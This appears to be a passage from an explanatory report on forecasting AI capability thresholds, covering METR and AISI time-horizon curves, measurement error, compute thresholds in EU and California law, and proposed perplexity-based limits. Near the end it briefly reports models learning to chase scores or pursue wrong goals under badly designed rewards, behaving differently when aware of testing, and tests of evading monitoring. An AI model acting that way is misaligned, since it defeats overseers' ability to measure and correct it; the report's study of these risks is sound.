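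A flexible curve can pass close to every observed result by fitting the noise, so METR also tested each curve on tasks left out of the fit. For each AI model, it removed one family of similar tasks at a time, refitted the curve to the rest, and predicted the model's success on the missing family. Leaving out single tasks would have been too lenient a test, because the curve could still have been fitted to near-identical tasks from the same family.

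The shared slope had the lowest error on both of METR's measures. Estimating a separate slope for each AI model evidently added more noise than information. METR reached the shared slope by pulling the separate slopes towards their average instead of towards zero, and predictions kept improving as it strengthened the pull. The penalty in the original software therefore pulled the slopes towards the wrong value. Several other curves, including the Weibull and the standard logistic, had similar errors, so this test could not show which of them was best.

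Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with METR's data. They divided the 79 task families into five groups, predicted each group from the other four, and scored the predictions in twelve ways. Some scores test the estimated horizon directly, by penalising an AI model's failures on tasks shorter than its horizon and its successes on longer ones. The shared slope did better than METR's separate slopes on eleven of the twelve.

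Nguyen and Fithian's own two curves, which let difficulty rise unevenly with task length, then beat the shared slope on all twelve. They fitted one shape for all the AI models, whereas METR had tried fitting a separate flexible curve for each model, which did not help. Most of the improvement was for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the curves nearly coincided for the strongest models, so a forecaster interested in frontier models would currently gain little from the extra flexibility.

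Leaving out task families tests whether a curve can predict results on new tasks of familiar lengths, but not whether it can do so for tasks longer than any in the suite. Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty could level off or rise steeply for tasks longer than a day, and that checks on a straight-line fit would not detect the change.

### Public and private tasks

Contamination, or training on material from a test, can also distort a curve. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, including all five from RE-Bench, a set of long AI research problems. When METR refitted the curves without the public tasks, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

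A handful of tasks caused this. The table shows the public tasks on which Claude Opus 4.5, the previous version, had scored below 100%, except one that both models always failed.

| Public task | Opus 4.5 success rate | Opus 4.6 success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic regression (finding a formula that fits data) | 0% | 83% |
| RE-Bench: training a small chat model | 0% | 100% |
| RE-Bench: speeding up a model on coding contests | 25% | 100% |
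| RE-Bench: small scaling-law experiment | 25% | 86% |
| RE-Bench: repairing an embedding | 50% | 100% |

Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench problems. The model is also unusually good at optimisation problems of this kind. METR concluded that the scores were probably genuine and that the horizon is very sensitive to a few tasks.

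In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin estimates a larger risk of contamination. He could confirm 35 of the task families that METR's original suite took from HCAST, its main source of tasks. Eleven consist of tasks with public solutions, and another ten consist of public tasks without public solutions. METR's later count covers individual tasks whose text and solutions are both public, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The refit without public tasks would miss contamination in tasks that METR classes as private.

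### Errors in the measure of difficulty

METR's curve treats the human time for each task as exact, but that time comes from a few timed attempts or, where nobody succeeded or tried, from an estimate. By comparing repeated attempts at the same task, METR found that 80% of individual times fall within about a factor of three of the true length. Averaging three attempts reduces the factor to about 1.8. For estimates, the factor is about four.

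Random errors in task lengths bias the horizons. The tasks that appear longest are more likely to have lengths that are too high by chance, so a model that solves them seems to have a longer horizon than it does. Errors also make the curve look flatter, which shortens 80% horizons. As a rough test, METR capped every task length at eight hours, and recent models' 50% horizons fell by 10–15%.

METR also used SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate", which adds more noise to the task lengths to estimate what the horizon would be without any. METR created 200 datasets at each of several levels of extra noise, refitted the curve to each, and extended the trend in the results back to zero noise. For Opus 4.6, the trend implies that doubling the variance of the noise would lengthen the 50% horizon by about 57% on average, so removing the noise would divide it by 1.57, reducing it from 12 hours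 to 7.6.

| Curve fitted to Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon, all tasks | With noise correction, all tasks | With noise correction, private tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own slope | 12.0 hours | 7.6 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Logistic, 99.5% reliability ceiling | 11.2 hours | 7.1 hours | 5.2 hours |
| Logistic, shared slope | 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours | 5.6 hours |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 6.8 hours | 5.2 hours |

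The correction brings the four curves closer together, partly because noise hardly affects the one with a shared slope. The correction is still very uncertain. In individual simulations, adding the same amount of noise again increased the horizon by anywhere from 0 to 150%. METR could not rule out a true reduction anywhere between 0 and 60%.

Other errors work in the opposite direction. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included the people who had failed at a task, whom METR's averages leave out. This raised the horizons by 28–47%, because averaging only the successful times understates the difficulty of tasks that some people fail. Witkin also objects to the choice of people. By his count, the original suite had about three successful times per task, mostly from engineers in METR's professional network. They were paid by the hour, which rewarded slow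 work, but they also earned bonuses for speed, so the direction of any bias is unclear.

ErnestScribbler found that an error common to all tasks, as large as the typical difference between people, would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. One possible bias that remains untested is that METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, these people's times would understate the difficulty of those tasks in particular, and the doubling time could also be wrong.

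A reliable doubling time is enough to describe the pace of progress, but forecasting when a model will pass a capability threshold also requires the level of the horizon. With Whitfill and colleagues' elasticity of 0.454, a 2.3-fold error in the horizon is equivalent to a sixfold error in compute. On the invented curve, P(pass) = 1/(1 + exp(−3(x − 26.5))), the probability at 10^26 FLOP changes from 18% to 71% if the midpoint is lower by that factor, or to 2% if it is higher.

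### A cyber trend that new models broke

A curve can pass all of these checks and still fail to predict the next model's performance. AISI estimates an AI model's 80% horizon, the length of hacking task at which it succeeds 80% of the time. In these tasks, models must find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained systems. To set task lengths, AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

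In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours requires about five doublings, or 39 months at the older rate and 23 at the newer one. METR published results for Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and for Mythos Preview about seven months later, in May 2026. Mythos Preview solved all of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt.

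AISI had refitted its trend leaving out each model in turn, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The trend therefore did not depend on a single outlier. However, this test could not detect a later change in the trend, because every refit used models from the same period. AISI said it was unclear whether the two new models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

A better test of a forecasting method is to withhold later results and see how well the method predicts them. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to results up to a given date, measured the errors over the next six months, then added one more result and repeated the process. On three of four measures of ability, including METR's horizons, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before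 answering, and one for earlier models. Reasoning models were improving two to three times as fast as earlier models.

Several curves that bend upwards predicted almost as well, so Epoch AI could not determine the exact rate of growth. It also found no acceleration on the fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which models get five attempts and no tools. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train on the results. Developers can do the same with hacking contests, but not with many real attacks.

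### When the hardest tasks are too easy

AISI could not say how far above the trend the new models were, because its longest task takes an expert 12 hours and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview always solved all six. GPT-5.5 always solved five, and it always solved the sixth when AISI removed the token limit.

Such results put a lower limit on a model's horizon but no upper limit. Suppose, for example, that an AI model attempts six independent ten-hour tasks once each and passes them all, and that its curve has a slope of 1.

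| Assumed 50% horizon | Chance of passing all six ten-hour tasks |
|---|---|
| 10 hours | 1.6% |
| 40 hours | 26% |
| 100 hours | 56% |
| 1,000 hours | 94% |

The results make a horizon as short as ten hours implausible, but they don't set an upper limit, because they become steadily more probable as the assumed horizon grows. Only failures on harder tasks could stop the estimate from rising. A logit fitted only to models that passed has the same problem.

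The lower limit is also weaker than it looks. If the six tasks are a random sample of long hacking tasks, solving all six is consistent with a true success rate as low as 54%, at 95% confidence. Repeating the attempts adds little information, because an AI model usually gets the same result each time it tries a given task.

Without the token limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. The limit also keeps results comparable over time, but it understates what a model could do for an attacker with a larger budget. In its simulated network attacks, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens and found that more would probably still help. A trend under a fixed limit is therefore a reasonable way to estimate the pace of progress, but not a reliable way to tell whether a model has passed a threshold.

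Those simulated attacks, including the 32-step one described earlier, are harder than the short tasks, and models still sometimes fail them. A newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in three of ten attempts. An earlier checkpoint had not solved it. A forecaster who recorded only one score and one compute figure per model name would miss gains like this between checkpoints.

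METR reached the same limit and has since extended its task suite. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November update by Kinniment and colleagues added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and found that AI models do worse when success depends on judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tasks like these put failures back into the data, but people have to do much of the scoring, which is slower and less consistent than an automatic check.

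### The dispute over a few long tasks

The blogger shash42 mainly complained that progress in 2025 took place between horizons of one and four hours, where METR's suite had 14 tasks, so one or two extra successes could noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. The tasks' topics were also public, and many were hacking contests and machine-learning problems, which developers were training on anyway. A commenter pointed out that Opus 4.5 averaged 75% across the tasks, GPT-5 70% and OpenAI's o3 66%, yet Opus 4.5's horizon was about twice GPT-5's and three times o3's.

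The blogger, shash42, also suspected that the logistic curve produced the exponential trend almost automatically, and reproduced the trend using only the average scores and a fixed slope of 0.7. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, replied that a crude straight-line fit also gave an exponential trend, because METR's task lengths are spread roughly evenly on a log scale while AI models' average scores rise at a steady rate. Another commenter estimated horizons without assuming any curve and found a similar trend with wider margins of error. An author of METR's original paper agreed that the limited number and range of tasks was among the main reasons people read too much into the results.

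METR has published wide margins of error from the start. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, and METR's David Rein urged people to take the word "noisy" literally. METR also considers the mix of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any choice of curve. Even in its enlarged suite, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of at least eight hours. The critics are therefore right that a single new model's horizon is weak evidence of a sudden acceleration. The long-run trend is better supported, since it covers many models and holds up when the curve is changed.

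Even a well-measured horizon may not apply to real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) compares horizons with the success rates that companies have recorded for AI agents on their own research. The agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI.

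Part of the gap arises because METR times skilled people who are new to a task, while a company's researchers already know their code. Naam estimates that this accounts for up to a factor of ten, which would still leave a factor of three or four. His OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks, and the horizons in his comparison are extrapolations. But measured results also show a gap in the same direction. METR's curve gives Opus 4.6 about a 70% chance of completing a three-hour task, while OpenAI put its agents' success on two-to-four-hour research tasks at 23% in March 2026, a month after Anthropic released Opus 4.6. The AI models differ, so the comparison is only approximate. If a threshold concerns AI that speeds up research, company records like OpenAI's are more relevant than METR's curve.

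### Checking a curve fitted to compute

When the input is compute, each AI model supplies only one point on the curve, so the checks have less data to work with. They also need some changes:

1. Group models with similar predicted probabilities and compare the share that passed with the prediction. With few models, this catches only gross errors. If the invented curve gives each of ten independent models an 18% chance, between zero and four will pass 98% of the time. If their true chance were 36%, the number would still fall in that range 73% of the time.
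2. Refit with a probit and with a curve that has thicker tails, and compare the probabilities at the planned level of compute, not only near the midpoint.
3. Leave out whole families of models that share a base or a developer's recipe. If the forecaster leaves out one model at a time, a close relative in the sample can make the prediction look better than it is.
4. Sort the models by compute, fit the curve to the smaller ones and predict the larger ones. Repeat this by release date, since better algorithms can move the midpoint even when compute stays the same.
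5. Count the models on each side of the threshold. If all have failed, or all have passed, the forecaster needs continuous scores. If the best models solve every task, testers need harder ones.

The forecaster can then include the errors from these checks in the uncertainty about the midpoint. For example, a 2.3-fold error in the horizon corresponds to about 0.8 orders of magnitude of compute. The forecaster can treat this as one standard deviation of the midpoint and average over it, using a probit with the same midpoint and spread as the invented logit. The probability of passing then rises from 20% to 31% at 10^26 FLOP, and from 0.7% to 6.7% at 10^25.

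## Setting compute limits and reporting the forecast

To set a compute limit, a developer or government decides what probability of passing a capability threshold it will tolerate. It then uses the curve that relates compute to the probability of passing to find the training compute at which a model reaches that probability. Statisticians call this inverse prediction.

### From a tolerated probability to a compute limit

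Solving the logit for log compute gives:

x = x₅₀ + ln(p/(1 − p))/b

Here x₅₀ is the midpoint, b the slope and p the tolerated probability. On the invented curve, P(pass) = 1/(1 + exp(−3(x − 26.5))), a tolerance of 1% means log-odds of −4.6. The limit is therefore 1.53 orders of magnitude below the midpoint, at about 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The probit version uses the spread, s:

x = x₅₀ + s·Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. It is −2.33 for p = 1%. With the invented spread of 0.605, the limit is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

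Both results are for a known midpoint. Averaging over an uncertain midpoint raises small probabilities, so it lowers the limit. The table applies this averaging to the invented curves, again with a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude for the midpoint. All limits are in FLOP.

| Tolerated probability | Logit, known midpoint | Probit, known midpoint | Logit, averaged | Probit, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
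| 10% | 5.9 × 10^25 | 5.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^25 |
| 1% | 9.3 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 4.1 × 10^24 | 4.7 × 10^24 |
| 0.01% | 2.7 × 10^23 | 1.8 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 3.8 × 10^23 |

The limits in the top row differ by less than a factor of two, and those in the bottom row by a factor of 16. A limit in the bottom row is on the flat part of the curve, where nearly every model in any sample has failed, so the forecaster's choice of curve, not the data, determines how quickly the estimated probability shrinks as compute falls. A government that tightened its tolerance from 1% to 0.01% would have to cut its limit by a factor of 34 under the logit and seven under the probit.

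Toxicologists have a partial remedy. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Benchmark Dose Technical Guidance* (2012) recommends reporting the dose that adds a 10% risk, which is close to the smallest increase animal studies can detect. For many carcinogens, the agency then draws a straight line from a cautious estimate of that dose down to zero risk. Applying the same rule to the known-midpoint limits at 10% would put the 1% limit at 5–6 × 10^24 FLOP and the 0.01% limit at 5–6 × 10^22, whichever curve the forecaster uses. The rule is cautious on the invented logit because a tenfold cut in compute cuts a small probability about twentyfold, while the straight line assumes only a tenfold reduction. With a slope of 1.5, the same cut in compute would reduce the probability only 4.5-fold, and the straight line would understate the risk.

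The limit also depends on whether the slope includes gains from better algorithms. In the earlier example, where algorithms accounted for half of the slope of 3, a developer using today's algorithms has an 18% chance of passing at 10^26 FLOP, and the slope for compute alone is 1.5. The developer's probability falls to 1% at about 9 × 10^23 FLOP. A regulator that immediately applied the pooled curve's limit of 9 × 10^24 FLOP would accept a probability of about 4.5%.

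### Compute thresholds in law

Neither the European Union nor California derived its compute threshold from a stated tolerance. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, but may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as benchmark results and the number of business users.

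California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets its compute threshold at 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same revenue figure, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and a similar Illinois law takes effect at the start of 2027. On the invented curve, a model at the EU's compute threshold would have a 1.1% chance of passing, and one at California's would have an 18% chance.

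Lawmakers chose compute partly because developers know it early. According to the preamble to the AI Act, training a large model requires planning and allocating compute in advance, so a developer can tell before training ends whether the model will cross the threshold. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, add that compute correlates with capability, is easy to quantify and can be verified by outsiders. They defend it as an initial filter that should trigger notification and testing but should not be the only basis for choosing a model's safeguards.

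One objection is that algorithmic progress moves the midpoint while the legal threshold stays fixed. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each year's public training recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given level of ability 12-fold, and better model recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, a developer in 2025 needed about a 44th of the compute it would have needed in 2019. The experiments used at most 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the EU's threshold, and fairly easy benchmarks, so the rate at the frontier could differ. Whitfill and colleagues' best estimate, from larger models, was a faster 3.5-fold a year.

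Suppose the invented curve's input is effective compute, and better algorithms triple the effective compute per raw FLOP every year. A model trained with 10^25 raw FLOP would have a 1.1% chance of passing if trained this year, 4.4% next year, 16% in two years and 45% in three years. To hold the probability at about 1%, a legislature would have to cut its raw compute threshold by two-thirds every year.

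The other main objection is that compute is a loose proxy for ability, even among models of the same age. Sara Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Later events have supported this. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5. An Epoch analyst also believed that OpenAI had judged GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model.

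Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP is a bigger problem for California's SB 53. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that these include models that advanced the frontier of capability. If Anthropic's figure covers all stages of training, those models are not "frontier models" under SB 53, and Anthropic would not have to publish the report that the law requires with each new frontier model. The law's company-wide duties could still apply if Anthropic has trained at least one model above 10^26 FLOP.

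Defenders of compute thresholds reply that legislators can update them and combine them with other criteria. The AI Act lets the Commission change the 10^25 FLOP threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and California's SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend updates to its definitions every year. These provisions help with the moving midpoint if officials act quickly enough. They do less about compute being a loose proxy for capability, because a threshold low enough to catch an efficient frontier model would also catch many weak ones. SB 53's revenue criterion exempts small developers from the heaviest duties, but it is unrelated to what a model can do.

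*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26, with 90% confidence in each range. It also forecasts that the number of new models above each of these fixed thresholds will grow every year. A threshold set at a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far would capture a steadier 14 to 16 models a year.

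A relative compute threshold keeps the regulator's workload stable, but the tolerated risk rises as the largest training run grows. If that run grew from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP, the compute threshold would rise from 10^26 to 10^27. On the invented curve, a model just below it would then have an 82% chance of passing the capability threshold instead of 18%. The forecast for 10^26 may also prove too high because it extrapolated growth in compute, and GPT-5 and Anthropic's 2026 models show that developers sometimes reach the frontier with less.

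### Limits on pretraining loss

In late 2026 OpenAI proposed basing limits on log-perplexity instead of compute. Log-perplexity is another name for pretraining loss, which is the average over a text of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token. In natural logarithms, a log-perplexity of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the right token, and 0.76 to 47%. Loss falls with better data and algorithms as well as with more compute, so a limit on loss would not need adjusting each time training became more efficient. For this reason, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thought it a much better basis than compute.

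OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports scores for the company's models on a dataset of its internal code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model that scored about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics, and Pachocki expected further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70. He proposed that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only after reaching a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone was a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

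The proposal does not say what loss the first limit should be. Reuters also noted, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), that the proposal does not specify the milestone, how developers would measure it or who would verify it. Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, added some detail in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose that the criteria for passing the first threshold focus on whether people can monitor the model, and that developers use perplexity alongside other evaluations. They also say that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September for safety work, which put it at a competitive disadvantage that shared standards would spread across developers.

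Comparing loss between companies is difficult because they divide text into tokens differently and use different test data. Microsoft showed that it is possible by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's dataset, with OpenAI's permission. It reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, similar to that of the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures are directly comparable because both companies' models use the same tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. For models with different tokenizers, Microsoft suggested reporting the loss per byte of text. Another difficulty is that nobody knows how low loss can go. Pachocki expects that as loss nears its minimum, smaller improvements will correspond to larger gains in ability, so a limit of a given size would become less strict over time.

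In Anthropic's reply, Kaplan included the company's loss curve and agreed that developers should work on shared measures. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures behind his main criticism, that loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning. The capability score is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
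|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan also warned that developers could game a loss target, and that limiting only pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. In Anthropic's automated tests, models with larger pretraining runs showed less misaligned behaviour, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautioned that this trend is hard to interpret because larger models are also more aware of being tested. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) describes another of Anthropic's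 concerns, that developers could spend a pause in pretraining finding better ways to train.

Kaplan prefers to combine benchmarks of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up research, outside auditors based inside companies, and a delay before a company uses a new frontier model internally to build the next one. These measures would flag a model like o3. But most of his examples come from 2024 and 2025, when OpenAI's pretraining had nearly stalled. thezvi points out that GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. In 2026 loss began falling quickly again, and Anthropic's unreleased November model had both a much lower loss and a clearly higher capability score than Fable 5.2. Loss is therefore a poor basis for a limit by itself, but a low loss can be an early sign of gains that a developer has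 not yet drawn out through later training. OpenAI's wording, "perplexity and other measurements", is broad enough to include Kaplan's measures.

### When the trend breaks

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), METR's analysis of OpenAI's figures, fits two connected straight lines to the log-perplexity of released models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.69, the middle of the range where Pachocki expects new abilities, would take more than three years at the old rate and five and a half months at the new one.

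The new rate comes from few models, so a forecast that extrapolates it needs an explanation for the break. The blogger gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the break matches public information. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and Brockman described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research arriving at once. On this account, OpenAI was catching up, and the steep fall may not last. OpenAI itself attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and compute and less to automation, though it says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected a measurement error. OpenAI acknowledges that its test dataset is small, and its tokenizer changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

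The break's effect on a probability curve fitted to earlier models depends on its cause. If loss fell because OpenAI used more compute, the curve still applies to the new models. If loss fell because data and algorithms became ten times as efficient, then in the invented example a model trained with 10^26 raw FLOP has an 82% chance of passing, but the old curve gives 18%. The midpoint is now ten times lower, so every compute limit calculated from the old midpoint is ten times too high.

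A forecast from release dates is even more sensitive to a change in the rate of progress. Suppose the best current model is at 15 points on the invented ability scale, where the threshold is 25, and ability has been rising by 5 points a year. The logit gives next year's model an 18% chance of passing. If ability now rises twice as fast, the chance is 50%. If it rises seven times as fast, the same speedup as in the fall in loss, the chance is 99.9%.

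Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR note of 5 December on why OpenAI's loss departed from its trend while two capability indices stayed on theirs. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. If so, some of the gain from pretraining might appear only at larger token budgets than the tests allow, and a forecaster would need results at several budgets to see it. Until those results exist, the forecaster can fit the curve with and without a change of trend in February 2026 and report both probabilities.

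A curve fitted to data from before the break would be no more reliable with loss as its input. The models in that data had losses between about 0.99 and 0.88, so a model with a loss of 0.76 is well outside the sample. The slope also depends heavily on which models are compared. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, the capability score rose by 10 points while loss fell by 0.028, but from GPT-4o to o3 it rose by 22 points while loss fell by 0.002. The second slope is about 30 times as steep because most of o3's gain came from reinforcement learning, which would need a separate term in the index.

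### Stating the forecast

Here is a poor statement about a planned training run, based on the invented curve:

> Ten times as much compute would make the model 45% more likely to be dangerous.

A better one, also invented, would be:

> If the developer trains the planned model with 10^26 FLOP of effective compute, measured relative to 2026 algorithms, the model has a 25% chance of passing the threshold. To pass, it must finish the 32-step simulated attack at least once in ten runs with 100 million tokens per run. With 10^27 FLOP, the chance is 75%, a rise of 50 percentage points. Given uncertainty about the midpoint, the 90% ranges are 2–72% at 10^26 FLOP, 28–98% at 10^27 FLOP, and 26–64 points for the rise. The 25% and 75% estimates come from a logit averaged over the midpoint, and a matching probit gives 26% and 74%. The sample is 40 models from eight families, trained with 10^24 to 2 ×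 10^26 FLOP, so the figure for 10^27 is an extrapolation.

The 45 in the poor statement is the marginal effect at 10^26 FLOP rather than the gain from a tenfold increase in compute. That gain is 64 points if the midpoint is fixed. Averaging over uncertainty about the midpoint reduces it to 50 points, because a tenfold increase adds less if the true midpoint is well above or below both levels of compute. "45% more likely" is also ambiguous and gives no starting probability. From 18%, it could mean a rise to 26% or to 63%. Finally, "dangerous" is not defined as an event that anyone could check afterwards.

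The statement should describe the sample so that readers can see which part of the forecast rests on data. A reader who knows that the largest model in the sample used 2 × 10^26 FLOP can give the first probability more weight than the second. Ten times as many models of the same sizes would narrow the range for the midpoint, but they would not test the curve at 10^27 FLOP.

A compute limit needs the same details, plus the tolerated probability and the date when someone will recalculate it. In the invented example, the limit for a 1% chance of passing with 2026 algorithms is 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP under the averaged logit and 4.7 × 10^24 under the averaged probit. If algorithms became three times as efficient within a year, both limits would fall to about 1.5 × 10^24 raw FLOP.
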